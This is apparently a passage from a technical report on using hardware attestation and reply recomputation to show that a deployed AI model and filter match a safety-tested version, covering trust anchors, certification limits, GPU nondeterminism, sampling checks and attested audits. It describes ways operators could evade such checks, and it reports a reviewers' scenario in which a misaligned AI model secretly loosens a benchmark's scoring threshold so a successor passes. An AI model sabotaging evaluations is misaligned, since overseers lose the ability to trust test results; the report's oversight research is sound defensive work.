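If nothing links the processor and GPU reports, an operator can run the model on a server whose GPUs have altered firmware, then present that server's genuine processor report with genuine GPU reports from another machine, and every signature will be valid. TEE.fail showed that even linking the reports does not help if the operator can forge the processor's report.

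A model too large for one GPU must be divided among several, which exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. The joint TDX and GPU format by Kostal and colleagues assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data over NVLink, so it suits eight GPUs that each run a separate small model, but not one large model spread across all eight. NVIDIA's B200 and B300 GPUs can support the large model because they can encrypt NVLink traffic among up to eight GPUs, but the auditor would need evidence that the operator had enabled the encryption. NVIDIA offers separate attestation for the firmware of the switches between the GPUs.

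### Three types of trust anchor

A relying party also has to know whose word it is accepting. Spina and colleagues distinguish three types of *trust anchor* according to what lies between the chip and the relying party:

| MITRE's type | What the relying party trusts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A, silicon-rooted | The chip maker's keys and certificates | An auditor checks an AMD report against AMD's root key |
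| B, provider-mediated | The chip maker's keys and a service run by the cloud provider | The cloud provider checks the report and issues a signed result |
| C, vendor-service-mediated | The chip maker both as manufacturer and as operator of a checking service | NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service fits this description |

One server can have more than one type of anchor. If an auditor checks the processor's report directly but accepts NVIDIA's result for the GPUs, the processor has a type A anchor and the GPUs have type C. Spina and colleagues require operators to disclose the type for each part. They do not rank the types, because a customer may have good reasons to trust a cloud provider. Their default for end users, who usually have not chosen the provider, is to accept only type A. These users would reject a result from NVIDIA's service and have to check the GPU reports another way.

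Types A and C are less distinct in practice. An auditor who checks an AMD report still downloads certificates from AMD, and a local NVIDIA verifier still downloads reference values from NVIDIA. However, the auditor can keep these signed downloads and use them to check the original report. With a type C result, the auditor accepts the manufacturer's conclusion that the report passed, which could be wrong if the manufacturer's service is faulty or compromised.

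Amazon's Nitro does not fit well into a scheme that separates the chip maker from the cloud provider. Amazon designs the hardware, holds the root key and runs the data centre, so an auditor who uses only the chip maker's certificates is also trusting the cloud provider.

### When the examined company runs the verifier

The same overlap creates a conflict of interest if a cloud provider that develops models, such as Google, uses its own verification service to attest one of them. This problem is most obvious with type B anchors, but it can also occur with type C, since NVIDIA publishes models.

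One response is to bring in a third party. In June 2026, the certificate company DigiCert announced that it would independently attest systems in Google Cloud. Help Net Security's *DigiCert brings independent trust validation to confidential computing environments* reports that the company describes itself as a neutral root of trust, but not what evidence it will examine. DigiCert's signature would add little if it only signed Google's verdict, and much more if it applied its own policy to the original hardware reports.

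The verifier can also run inside a trusted execution environment. In the system by Schambach and colleagues, users attest the verification service before they send it their policy, so they can check which program will evaluate the reports. An operator could then run the verifier but could not alter it unnoticed. Somebody still has to check the verifier's own report, and a developer able to forge reports from its own hardware could forge that one too.

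An auditor's simplest remedy is to obtain the original signed reports and check them again. The result format by Kostal and colleagues has an optional field for these reports. The design in the MITRE draft keeps raw evidence on the machine for privacy, which makes an independent check harder.

### SPDM, a common language for devices

Several groups are trying to reduce the differences between vendors. At the lowest level, the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), from the industry standards body DMTF, defines the messages between a server and the devices in it. The server queries a device for the versions and algorithms it supports, fetches its certificates, sends it a challenge and requests signed measurements. NVIDIA's ConnectX-7, for example, supports all of these steps through SPDM 1.1, and NVIDIA also lists the newer ConnectX cards and its NVLink 6 switch chip as supporting SPDM.

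SPDM can also set up an encrypted connection. According to Alibaba Cloud, the GPU driver in the confidential virtual machine uses SPDM to agree on keys with the GPU, and from then on only encrypted data passes between them.

The protocol carries numbered measurements, but the manufacturer largely decides what each number refers to. Measurement 7 might cover start-up code in one company's device and a configuration setting in another's. NVIDIA's verifier even has to check that the manifests for NVIDIA's own driver and VBIOS do not both define the same number. A server can therefore collect measurements from many manufacturers' devices with one program, but it needs each manufacturer's reference values to interpret them.

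### Profiles of the token and manifest formats

The IETF's Entity Attestation Token gives results a common structure, and vendors add their own entries to it. A *profile* specifies which entries a particular kind of token contains and what they mean. NVIDIA calls the overall GPU result "x-nvidia-overall-att-result", while Alibaba Cloud calls it "x-acs-overall-att-result", so an auditor's software has to recognise both names. The names also change over time. For example, Intel warns customers that policies written for its older single-GPU results do not apply to multi-GPU ones.

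Kostal and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, want one profile that several verifiers could issue. It divides the result into parts for the processor, the virtual machine and each GPU. The processor and virtual machine parts separate facts the machine reported from conclusions the verifier added. Another entry records whether all the parts are provably bound to one another. Its possible values are "true", "false" and "unknown", so a verifier can report uncertainty that a bare pass would leave out.

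The profile is still an early draft and covers only Intel processors with NVIDIA GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Its sample result shows that a common format still leaves verifiers much discretion. The overall status is "affirming", the favourable verdict, although the processor's firmware is "OutOfDate" and two sets of GPU measurements had no reference values. The sample is only an illustration and was not carefully prepared, since its model field decodes to a Hopper chip while the measurements are from a Blackwell chip. However, a verifier with a lenient policy could produce the same combination of statuses and missing reference values. The profile's definition of the overall status still contains a drafting note about using the lowest status of any part.

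Reference values are also becoming more standardized. NVIDIA publishes them in CoRIM, the IETF's manifest format, as well as in an older one. A common format lets one program read every manufacturer's list, but each manufacturer still decides which components to list and how finely to divide them.

### TrustMee: reports that carry their own checking code

A verifier normally needs separate code for every platform. Trustee, an open-source verifier, treats Intel and AMD machines in Azure as different platforms from those outside it, because Azure wraps the hardware reports in its own format. Each piece of code reads data that an attacker may have written, so a bug in one can compromise the verifier's results for every platform.

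In February 2026, researchers from Aalto University, Ericsson and Ghent University proposed moving this code out of the verifier. Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMee*, describe the steps:

1. The attesting machine sends its report and either includes or identifies a small program that can check it.
2. The verifier hashes the program and runs it in a sandbox, so that a bug in it cannot take over the verifier.
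3. The program checks the signatures and extracts the measurements.
4. The verifier compares the measurements with its policy and signs a result in the standard format, including the program's digest and, where available, its signer.

A dishonest operator could send a program that approves everything. The digest in step 4 guards against this, but the verifier or relying party must keep a list of approved programs or signers, just as it keeps reference values for firmware. The auditor also learns which program checked the report, which an ordinary verifier may not disclose.

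Sadri Sinaki and colleagues wrote programs for their system, TrustMee, that check attestations from SEV-SNP, TDX and SGX. Once running, TrustMee took about as long as Trustee on the Intel platforms, and less than 3 milliseconds longer on AMD's when the verifier accelerated the cryptography. Two more programs check software above the hardware, but none of the five covers a GPU. One of these two reads the policy for a group of containers and lists the images and commands it permits, whereas Trustee reports only the policy's digest. A similar program could show an auditor the threshold set in a filter configuration instead of only the configuration's digest.

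TrustMee depends on the approved program being correct for its platform. If the manufacturer's program misreads a version number, every verifier that approves the program will repeat the mistake.

| Effort | What it standardises | What it leaves to vendors |
|---|---|---|
| SPDM | How a server requests certificates and signed measurements from a device | What each measurement covers |
| Entity Attestation Token and its profiles | The structure of a result and, within one profile, the names of its entries | Extra entries and, outside a shared profile, their meaning |
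| CoRIM | The format of reference values | The values, and which components have them |
| TrustMee | How a verifier runs platform-specific checking code | Writing correct code and defining what its output means |

### Minimum fields for a safety case

Vendors designed most of these results for customers making a yes-or-no decision. In NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, for example, the decision is whether to release the key to a model's weights. An auditor comparing a deployed system with a tested one needs more detail. The following list is based on the gaps described above, and no standard contains it in this form.

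| Field | Why the safety case needs it |
|---|---|
| Identifiers of the processor and every accelerator, with the number expected | To detect a missing, duplicated or substituted chip |
| Digest and security version of each firmware component | The digest shows whether the firmware is the tested one, and the version whether it is too old to trust |
| Firmware status, its date and who assigned it | "Up to date" means different things on different platforms |
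| Debugging and confidential-mode settings | Either can remove the protection that the report assumes |
| Digests of the decrypted weights, tokenizer and any adapters | To connect the running model with the test results |
| Runtime settings in force, as readable values where possible | To check conditions such as a filter threshold of at most 0.5 |
| Time of each measurement, separate from the time of signing | A new signature can cover old measurements |
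| Nonce and a value tied to the auditor's connection | To rule out old and relayed reports |
| How the processor and accelerator reports are bound, or "unknown" | To detect GPU reports from another machine |
| Who ran the verifier, with digests of its code and policy | To expose a conflict of interest or a lenient policy |
| Components without a measurement or reference value | So that nobody mistakes a gap for a pass |
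| The original signed reports | So that the auditor can repeat the check |

Hardware can supply much of the information about chips and firmware. The entries for the model and its settings have to come from software in the virtual machine, so the record must also include that software's digest. Someone would still have to review the software, but one review could then cover every server running the same program.

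If servers A and B both produced such a record, an auditor could compare them even if A had an AMD processor and B an Intel one. The firmware digests would necessarily differ between the two manufacturers, but the auditor could directly compare the entries for the weights and the filter threshold, and would see that B had a 4-bit copy of the weights and a threshold of 0.7.

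## Why evaluation results are hard to reproduce on other hardware

Suppose server A has an AMD processor and server B an Intel one, and their GPUs belong to different generations. Even with full records of both servers, an auditor still has to find out whether the March results would hold on server B. This requires checking whether an attacker or the operator could defeat the protections that make server B's attestation report believable, then evaluating the model and its filter on that platform. Platforms are hard to compare because manufacturers set different terms for testing them. Model results are hard to reproduce because differences in GPU arithmetic can make identical weights give different replies to the same prompt, even if nobody has made a mistake.

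### Comparing the security of two platforms

Manufacturers keep much of their firmware closed, so outside reviewers either work from the compiled code or sign a confidentiality agreement to see the source code. The agreement allows a deeper review but may stop the reviewers from publishing their tests, in which case nobody else can repeat them on a rival's chip.

Manufacturers also declare different *threat models*, meaning the attackers and attacks that a product should withstand. Intel, for example, does not promise availability for TDX, because the hypervisor can always withhold processor time from a virtual machine. Crashing a protected virtual machine therefore breaks none of Intel's promises, but it would count as a failure on a platform whose manufacturer promised availability.

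Severity scores depend on assumptions about the attacker too. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System rates flaws from 0 to 10. Under version 3.1, a flaw that lets anyone on the network easily read all of a system's secrets scores 7.5, but the same flaw scores 4.6 if the attacker has to touch the machine. An auditor who distrusts the operator would consider the two about equally serious, because the operator has physical access.

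Vulnerability counts don't reliably show which vendor's firmware is more secure. Intel (2026) advertises in its Platform Security Report that AMD reported 77% more vulnerabilities in its confidential-computing firmware than Intel did from 2023 to 2025. That could mean that AMD's firmware is worse, that more people examined it, or that AMD classifies faults as vulnerabilities more readily. Intel also benefits from the comparison.

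### What Google's reviews of Intel TDX found

Joint public reviews avoid some of these obstacles because the manufacturer shows its code to an outside team, which publishes its findings. Google has reviewed TDX with Intel twice. In the first review, Google Project Zero (2023) and Google Cloud examined the source code of version 1.0 before its release. Popular Science reported that they identified 81 possible lines of attack and confirmed ten security problems, which Intel dealt with before the processors entered production. According to SecurityWeek, most of the problems were logic errors and only two involved unsafe memory handling.

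Version 1.5 of Intel TDX added almost 35,000 lines of code and the ability to move a protected virtual machine to another server while it is running. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's second review, in mid-2025. This time the team had a TDX machine to experiment on as well as the source code. The researchers read the code, wrote tools to test unusual sequences of commands, and used Google's Gemini model to look for flaws. Standard code-analysis programs found little.

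Of the five vulnerabilities found, one would have let a malicious hypervisor take full control of a protected virtual machine, and the other four could leak confidential memory from the TDX module. Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* adds that Google reported 35 further weaknesses, bugs and possible improvements. Google found no sign that anyone had exploited the vulnerabilities against its own cloud customers.

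The scope of the review matters as much as its findings:

| Part of TDX | Did Google review it? |
|---|---|
| TDX module, version 1.5 | Yes |
| Loaders that verify and start the module | Briefly |
| MCHECK, which checks that the server's settings are safe for TDX | No, because the source code was unavailable |
| Quoting Enclave, which signs attestation reports | No, outside the scope |
| Program that checks both servers before a virtual machine moves | No, because it was not ready |
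| Attacks that infer secrets from patterns of memory access | No, outside the scope |

Google's review of TDX did not cover the program that signs the attestation report, and Swidowski and colleagues describe MCHECK as undocumented, closed and complex. An auditor who reads "Google reviewed TDX" could easily think the review covered the whole chain behind the report.

Microsoft had already reviewed version 1.5 with Intel. According to Intel, the review took several months, ended with a joint hackathon, and finished before the release. Intel's technical report on the review lists six vulnerabilities. Google then found its five in the production version, so a careful review had missed serious flaws, and a third team would probably find more.

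Intel has fixed the five vulnerabilities Google found, starting with versions 1.5.24, 1.5.25 and 2.0.14 of the module, depending on the processor. Customers should install the fixes, but they will then be running different code from what Google reviewed. Somebody has to judge whether the changes affect the review's other conclusions.

### Common Criteria and FIPS 140-3 certificates

Certification follows a more uniform procedure, but a certificate may cover much less than its name suggests.

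*FIPS 140-3* is a US government standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and handles keys. An accredited laboratory tests the module's algorithms, key handling, self-tests and, for hardware, physical protection. The certificate lists exact versions and applies only inside the module's declared boundary. A certified module could correctly sign an attestation report that contains a false measurement from faulty firmware outside that boundary.

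*Common Criteria* is an international standard for evaluating almost any IT product. The manufacturer writes a *security target*, which describes the product, the threats it should resist and the assumed operating conditions. A laboratory checks the product against that document. Many certificates include an assurance level from 1 to 7, which mainly indicates how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, not how much security the manufacturer claims for it. Two level 4 certificates are hard to compare unless both manufacturers followed the same *protection profile*, a shared set of requirements for one type of product.

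The assumptions in the security target deserve the closest reading. If the security target assumes trustworthy administrators and a guarded building, the certificate is no evidence that the product is secure against a dishonest operator. Like S.A.F.E. endorsements, both kinds of certificate apply only to particular versions. Neither standard covers the behavior of a language model.

### A sum of three numbers

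An auditor who is satisfied with the platform still has to establish how the model behaves on it. The difficulty starts with simple addition.

Computers store a model's numbers in *floating-point* form, with a fixed number of significant digits. After each addition, the processor rounds the result to a number that the format can hold. In the 16-bit format FP16, the largest number is 65,504, and numbers of that size are 32 apart. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, add 65,504, −65,504 and 1 in two different orders:

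(65504 − 65504) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

65504 + (−65504 + 1) = 65504 − 65504 = 0

The processor follows the rules of FP16 arithmetic in both sums. In the lower one, the exact value of the bracket is −65,503. FP16 cannot represent that number, so the processor rounds it to −65,504 and the 1 is lost.

A language model adds thousands of products to get a single number, and repeats this for every *token* (a word or part of a word) it writes. The results can differ between hardware set-ups. The differences are usually tiny, but they can decide which token comes next if two are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two answers by one model to the same question. At one point, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up. On another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The model always took the most probable token, so the answers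 diverged there. Each later token depends on the earlier ones, so the answers may stay different.

### What determines the order of addition

A GPU performs each operation, such as multiplying two matrices, with a small program called a *kernel* (unrelated to the kernel of an operating system). To use many cores at once, a kernel can divide a long sum into parts, add up each part on a separate core, and then add the subtotals. Dividing the sum differently changes the order of addition.

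**GPU type.** Software libraries choose the kernel they expect to be fastest on each GPU. NVIDIA's GPUs contain circuits for matrix multiplication, called Tensor Cores, whose internal rounding is undocumented and varies between generations. Badash and colleagues give a sum of four products whose exact value is 0.002. NVIDIA's A100 returns 0.0020, and its L40S returns 0.

**Batch size.** A server processes requests from several users together in a *batch*, and the library may use a different kernel for a batch of 8 requests than for a batch of 32.

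A new version of a library may contain different kernels. Splitting a model across four GPUs instead of two also changes how the sums are divided.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) argues that the same prompt can get different replies mainly because the batch size changes with how many other people are using the service. Engineers often blame the unpredictable order in which a GPU's cores finish their work, but repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one GPU gives the same bits every time. An auditor could therefore send server B the same prompt twice, a minute apart, and get two different replies, although both attestation reports were identical and correct.

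### How much the results vary

Thinking Machines Lab gave a model with 235 billion weights the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

Test scores can also change with the hardware and batch size. Yuan and colleagues ran four models on 12 set-ups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts (two or four) and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation of each model's accuracy across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points. BF16 is a common 16-bit format with fewer significant digits than FP16, and FP32 is a 32-bit format with many more. AIME'24 and MATH500 are mathematics tests.

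| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 |

The paper's abstract understates the largest figure as "up to 9% variation in accuracy". With a standard deviation of 9.15 points across 12 set-ups, the best set-up must have solved at least six more of the test's 30 problems than the worst. The two DeepSeek models vary most on AIME'24, probably because they write long chains of reasoning in which an early difference can grow. MATH500 has many more problems, so gains and losses on individual problems largely cancel out.

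*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared three generations of NVIDIA GPU, using three models and four tests. Between 31% and 100% of the problems got different replies on at least one pair of GPUs. These figures count any difference in wording, so many of the final answers may have been the same.

Cooper and colleagues also found that one model's standard template inserts the current date into the system prompt. When a series of runs continued past midnight, the prompts no longer matched, and up to 37.6% of replies differed between GPUs in cases where they would otherwise have agreed. An auditor who didn't know about the date would have blamed the hardware. The researchers solved the problem by using the same date in every prompt.

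These experiments used mathematics, science and coding questions and, except in the Feynman test, small models, so the figures do not transfer directly to a test of hacking ability. But such a test may well resemble AIME'24, with few tasks and long chains of reasoning. If the model in the invented example solved one of 30 hacking tasks on server A and three on server B, the auditor could not tell from those two runs whether the 4-bit copy, the newer firmware or rounding caused the difference.

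Averaging over more runs reduces the variation between set-ups. When Yuan and colleagues let the first DeepSeek model choose tokens at random in BF16, the standard deviation between set-ups on AIME'24 was 1.7 points when they averaged 16 attempts at each problem and 0.4 when they averaged 64. They recommend reporting the average of several runs with error bars. A developer who plans to serve a model on two types of GPU could include both in those runs, then give a range in the safety case that covers both.

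Hardware can affect a score through its speed as well as through rounding. If a hacking test has a time limit, a model on a slower server can try fewer approaches, and confidential mode can slow a GPU considerably. A limit on the number of tokens or actions would be easier to reproduce than a limit in minutes.

### What deterministic operation costs

Engineers can make replies repeatable by reducing the rounding errors or by fixing the order of addition:

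| Method | What can still differ | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 for storage and arithmetic | About 2% of replies in one test | About twice the time and memory of BF16 |
| LayerCast: BF16 for storage, FP32 for arithmetic | Up to 3.4% of replies | 34% less memory than full FP32 |
| Batch-invariant kernels, with the same order of addition for every batch size | Replies on another type of GPU or with other software | 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 short replies |
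| ReproFuse: FP32 arithmetic in the same order on every GPU | One problem in one of 12 combinations of model and test | Runs 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast |

Yuan and colleagues designed LayerCast, Thinking Machines Lab designed the batch-invariant kernels, and Cooper and colleagues designed ReproFuse. With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. Later that month, LMSYS announced in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) that the open-source serving program SGLang had adopted the approach.

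Extra precision alone makes differences rarer but does not eliminate them. Cooper and colleagues found that in about 1% of positions the model's most likely token is at most about 10% more likely than the second most likely, and that smaller gaps are proportionally rarer. Reducing the rounding error tenfold therefore prevents about nine in ten of the token changes. Preventing all of them requires performing the operations in the same order with the same rounding.

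ReproFuse comes close to producing identical results on different GPUs by using simpler circuits that follow a published standard instead of Tensor Cores, whose rounding varies. It makes the matrix multiplications, which are most of the model's arithmetic, reproducible, but not the *attention* step, which relates each token to earlier ones and caused the one remaining difference. The method has so far worked on three types of NVIDIA GPU. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) extends the study of such differences to Huawei's Ascend 910, but Cooper and colleagues still call identical results across manufacturers an open problem.

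Repeatable results are not necessarily better evidence. If a developer tests with deterministic kernels and then serves customers with faster ones, anyone can repeat the test exactly, but customers will get replies the test never produced. A deterministic test also shows only one of the replies a model might give to a prompt. If one in 80 variants of a reply contained working attack code, the test would probably produce one of the other 79, and repeating it would not reveal the attack code. Determinism is more useful for checking whether a particular computation took place.

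### Checking a server by recomputing its replies

An auditor can test what server B is running by recomputing some of its replies with the approved weights on a computer the auditor trusts. The test doesn't depend on the signature of any chip in server B. An operator with a stolen signing key could forge an attestation report, but could not make an untested model's replies match the approved model's.

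Recomputation can also catch faults that attestation would miss. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug at Anthropic that prevented the most likely tokens from being chosen and went unnoticed for weeks. If approved software contains such a bug, its digest will still be correct. *DiFR* also cites tests in which some companies serving the open model Kimi K2 matched a reference version only 61% to 72% of the time on rough measures of tool use.

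If a model chooses tokens at random, the auditor needs the *seed*, the number from which the server generated its random numbers. Many serving programs add a random number to each token's score and choose the highest total. With the seed, the auditor can add the same random numbers, so any remaining difference comes from the computation of the scores. Here is an invented case:

| Token | Total on server B | Auditor's total |
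|---|---|---|
| know | 8.32 | 8.29 |
| have | 8.30 | 8.31 |
| need | 5.10 | 5.11 |

Server B chose "know", while the auditor's computer would have chosen "have". The auditor's computer scored "have" at 8.31 and "know" at 8.29, a gap of 0.02 that rounding could easily explain. If server B had chosen "need", the gap would have been 3.20, and the auditor would suspect another model or different settings.

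Karvonen and colleagues average these gaps over many tokens. They first collect gaps from trusted set-ups, which can include several types of GPU, to decide how large an average is acceptable. The auditor feeds in the finished reply all at once, which is typically three to five times faster than generating it. More than 98% of tokens match exactly. With 300 tokens, the method distinguished a 4-bit copy from the original almost perfectly, so it would probably expose the copy on server B.

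Allowing for more types of hardware makes the check less sensitive. When the honest set-ups included both A100 and H200 GPUs, the method still detected large changes to a 30-billion-weight model, but it detected a small increase in *temperature*, the setting that controls how random the model's output is, poorly. It detected that change well when the server and the verifier used the same H200 set-up. The auditor therefore benefits from knowing which GPU produced a reply and having a similar one.

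A dishonest operator could try to hide small changes within the tolerance. The 2025 paper *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* addresses an extreme case, in which someone smuggles a model's weights out of a data centre. It found that replies from OpenAI's service with fixed seeds differed at only a few positions, so an auditor could perhaps allow differences at those positions and insist on exact matches elsewhere.

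Badash and colleagues want to remove the tolerance. Their program, Hawkeye, imitates the rounding of three generations of Tensor Cores on an ordinary processor, and in their tests it reproduced every large matrix multiplication exactly. The server can keep its usual fast kernels, but the auditor has to know which GPU it used. To replay a whole response, the auditor would probably also need the batch size, the kernels and exact versions of the model's other operations. Cooper and colleagues describe this kind of replay as about ten times slower.

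Cryptographic proofs could show that a computation was correct without anyone repeating it, but they are still far too slow for this purpose. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion weights, so a 300-token reply would take about nine days.

The auditor can recompute the filter's decisions in the same way. If server B answered a request that the filter scores at 0.62, the server's threshold cannot have been 0.5. But recomputation can detect only what affects the sampled replies. It would not detect an open network connection that the model had not used, or a second model running on the same server for somebody else.

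The auditor also needs the weights, which a frontier developer is unlikely to hand over. The comparison may then have to run on the developer's premises, and the auditor has to make sure that the developer does not control the result. If the developer learns, before handing over its records, which replies the auditor will check, it can prepare correct ones. To prevent this, the developer can commit to the digests of all its replies before the auditor chooses a random sample.

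### How many replies to check

Suppose a fraction *f* of server B's replies come from a substituted model, and the auditor checks *k* replies chosen independently at random. Each check misses the substitution with probability 1 − *f*, so the chance of catching at least one substituted reply is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If 1% of replies are substitutes and the auditor checks 300, this gives 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%:

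| Share of replies substituted | 100 checks | 300 checks | 1,000 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 63% | 95% |

The number of checks needed does not depend on how many replies the server produces, so 300 are as informative for a service with a million replies a day as for one with a thousand. The checks do have to be independent, because 300 replies from one conversation would provide little evidence about a substitution that affected only other customers.

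The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every substituted reply in the sample. If the rounding tolerance causes the auditor to miss half of them, each check catches a substitution with probability *f*/2, and 300 checks give only a 78% chance of catching at least one. The auditor would need about 600 checks to restore the 95% chance. Short substituted replies are the most likely to be missed because they contain few tokens to average over.

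A strict threshold causes false alarms. If the check wrongly flags 1% of honest replies, an honest server has a 95% chance of at least one flag in 300 checks. A server that substitutes 1% of its replies and never triggers a false alarm has the same chance, so a single flag would not prove substitution. The auditor could recompute each flagged reply on the same type of GPU, with the original batch size and software, and investigate only those that still do not match.

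## From an attested test to a claim in the safety case

By recomputing replies, an auditor can find out which model a server ran, and attestation can identify the software around it. Neither shows that the system is safe. To get from a matching digest to a claim such as "this service gives no real help with cyberattacks", a safety case needs an argument with at least five premises:

1. The developer ran the test on a system with known digests.
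2. The deployed system reports the same digests.
3. Both reports are genuine and current.
4. The reports cover everything else that affects the result, or someone has shown that it does not matter.
5. The test bears on the risk in deployment.

If one premise is false, the deployed system may still be safe, but the attested test is no longer a good reason to think so.

### A test on a known system

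Suppose the developer kept an attestation report from server A that contains the digest of the weights. The report identifies the model but not the test, so someone could have altered the scoring program, substituted easier tasks or typed a different score into the safety case.

Outside reviewers raised a similar concern about Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that six people spent about four person-months on the review, with little contact with DeepMind. They object that the case does not treat the evaluation pipeline as a possible target for an attacker, which could be an AI model. In their example, a misaligned model that helps write DeepMind's code loosens a threshold in a safety benchmark's scoring program, so that a more capable successor passes the weakened test months later. The reviewers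 rate the plausibility of this scenario as low to moderate, but rising.

The best reply is to attest the whole test. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose a way to do this when the developer and the auditor distrust each other. The developer wants to keep the weights secret, and the auditor wants to keep the questions secret so that the developer cannot train on them. Both send their files to a trusted execution environment, called an enclave here. Each enclave starts from a public software image, creates a new key pair and publishes an attestation report that contains the public key. The two parties check that report and encrypt their files so that only this enclave can read them. There are three protocols:

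1. In *Prepare*, which is optional, the enclave quantises the developer's model, hashes both versions and signs a record that links the two digests.
2. In *Attestable Audit*, a new enclave receives the model from the developer, and the test code and questions from the auditor. It runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither party's code can interfere with the enclave's own program, and releases one overall score.
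3. In *Inference*, another enclave downloads the earlier records from a transparency log. It loads the developer's model and shuts down if the digest does not match. It then answers users' prompts and signs a record with each reply.

| Protocol | What the final attestation links | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | The full model and the quantised copy | Whether the two behave alike |
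| Attestable Audit | The model, the test code and questions, and the score | Whether the test is any good |
| Inference | The model, the prompt, the reply and the audit score | Filters and tools outside the enclave |

The paper's text describes the attestation as including the audit score, but the pseudocode signs only the digests of the model and the audit, then publishes the score separately. If a programmer followed the pseudocode, someone could put a false score next to a genuine attestation. Adding the score to the signed data would fix this.

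The design also makes it hard for a developer to repeat a test in secret and keep the best score. Every enclave has a new key, so the auditor has to encrypt the questions again for each run and knows how many runs there were. This does not help if the auditor colludes with the developer.

### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves with Llama 3.1 8B, quantised to 4 bits. The enclaves could not use a GPU, so the model ran on CPUs. For comparison, the researchers ran the same 4-bit model without an enclave, and a 16-bit version on an NVIDIA L40S GPU. They used 500 prompts each from MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (news articles to summarise) and ToxicChat (user messages, a few of which try to provoke harmful replies).

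| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Similarity of summaries to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |

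The enclave ran only 10% slower than the same number of cores without an enclave. It cost 2.2 times as much per token, mainly because it needed a larger machine that cost twice as much per hour.

With the enclave, the prototype costs about 48 times as much as GPU inference. The paper's introduction and conclusion give the ratio as 21.7, which is the figure for four cores without an enclave ($2.61 to $0.12).

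NVIDIA's figures for its B300 GPUs suggest a much smaller penalty. They compare the same GPUs with confidential mode on and off, so the fair comparison is with the enclave's effect on the same cores, not with the difference between a processor and a GPU:

| Comparison | Loss of speed | Price per token |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave against the same number of cores without one | 10% | 2.2 times |
| Enclave against the L40S GPU | 99% | 48 times |
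| B300 with confidential mode on against off (NVIDIA's own test) | 1% to 7.5% | Up to 1.08 times, if the hourly price is the same |

NVIDIA reported the smallest loss with long prompts and 32 simultaneous requests, and the largest with shorter prompts and 128 simultaneous requests. These are a vendor's figures for one model, and Schambach and colleagues measured far larger losses on an older GPU.

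For a long test, time may matter more than money. A hacking evaluation that generated 10 million tokens would cost about $580 in the prototype's enclave but take 63 days. The L40S would finish in under 14 hours, and a 7.5% loss of speed would add about an hour. Attested tests of large models are therefore probably practical only on GPUs with a confidential mode.

### The same digests in deployment

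Developers and operators change their systems so often that the second premise will usually be false, as it is for server B. The safety case can list in advance which differences are permitted and why, rather than require identical digests. For example, it might permit any GPU firmware above a minimum version and any filter threshold up to 0.5. A verifier can then check the permitted differences automatically, and a person needs to examine only those not on the list.

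The reasons have to be about behaviour. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could audit a quantised copy and deploy the full model, using the *Prepare* record to persuade others that the audit is "a valid approximation". But that record shows only where the copy came from. It also matters which version was tested. If a 4-bit copy fails at hacking, the original might still succeed, since it is usually somewhat more capable. Server B is in the better position because the testers used the original and the customers get the copy.

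A service may also run on thousands of servers, and an auditor who checks one learns little about the others. The *Inference* protocol attaches a record to every reply, so any customer can check the machine that answered. However, the record covers the filter only if the filter is part of the enclave's measured software.

### Genuine and current reports

An operator might steal a signing key or relay another machine's report. The best defences are to place the machines in independent custody and to tie each report to the auditor's connection. Schnabl and colleagues assume that memory encryption keeps out attackers with physical access, but the TEE.fail attack has since disproved this for some Intel and AMD servers.

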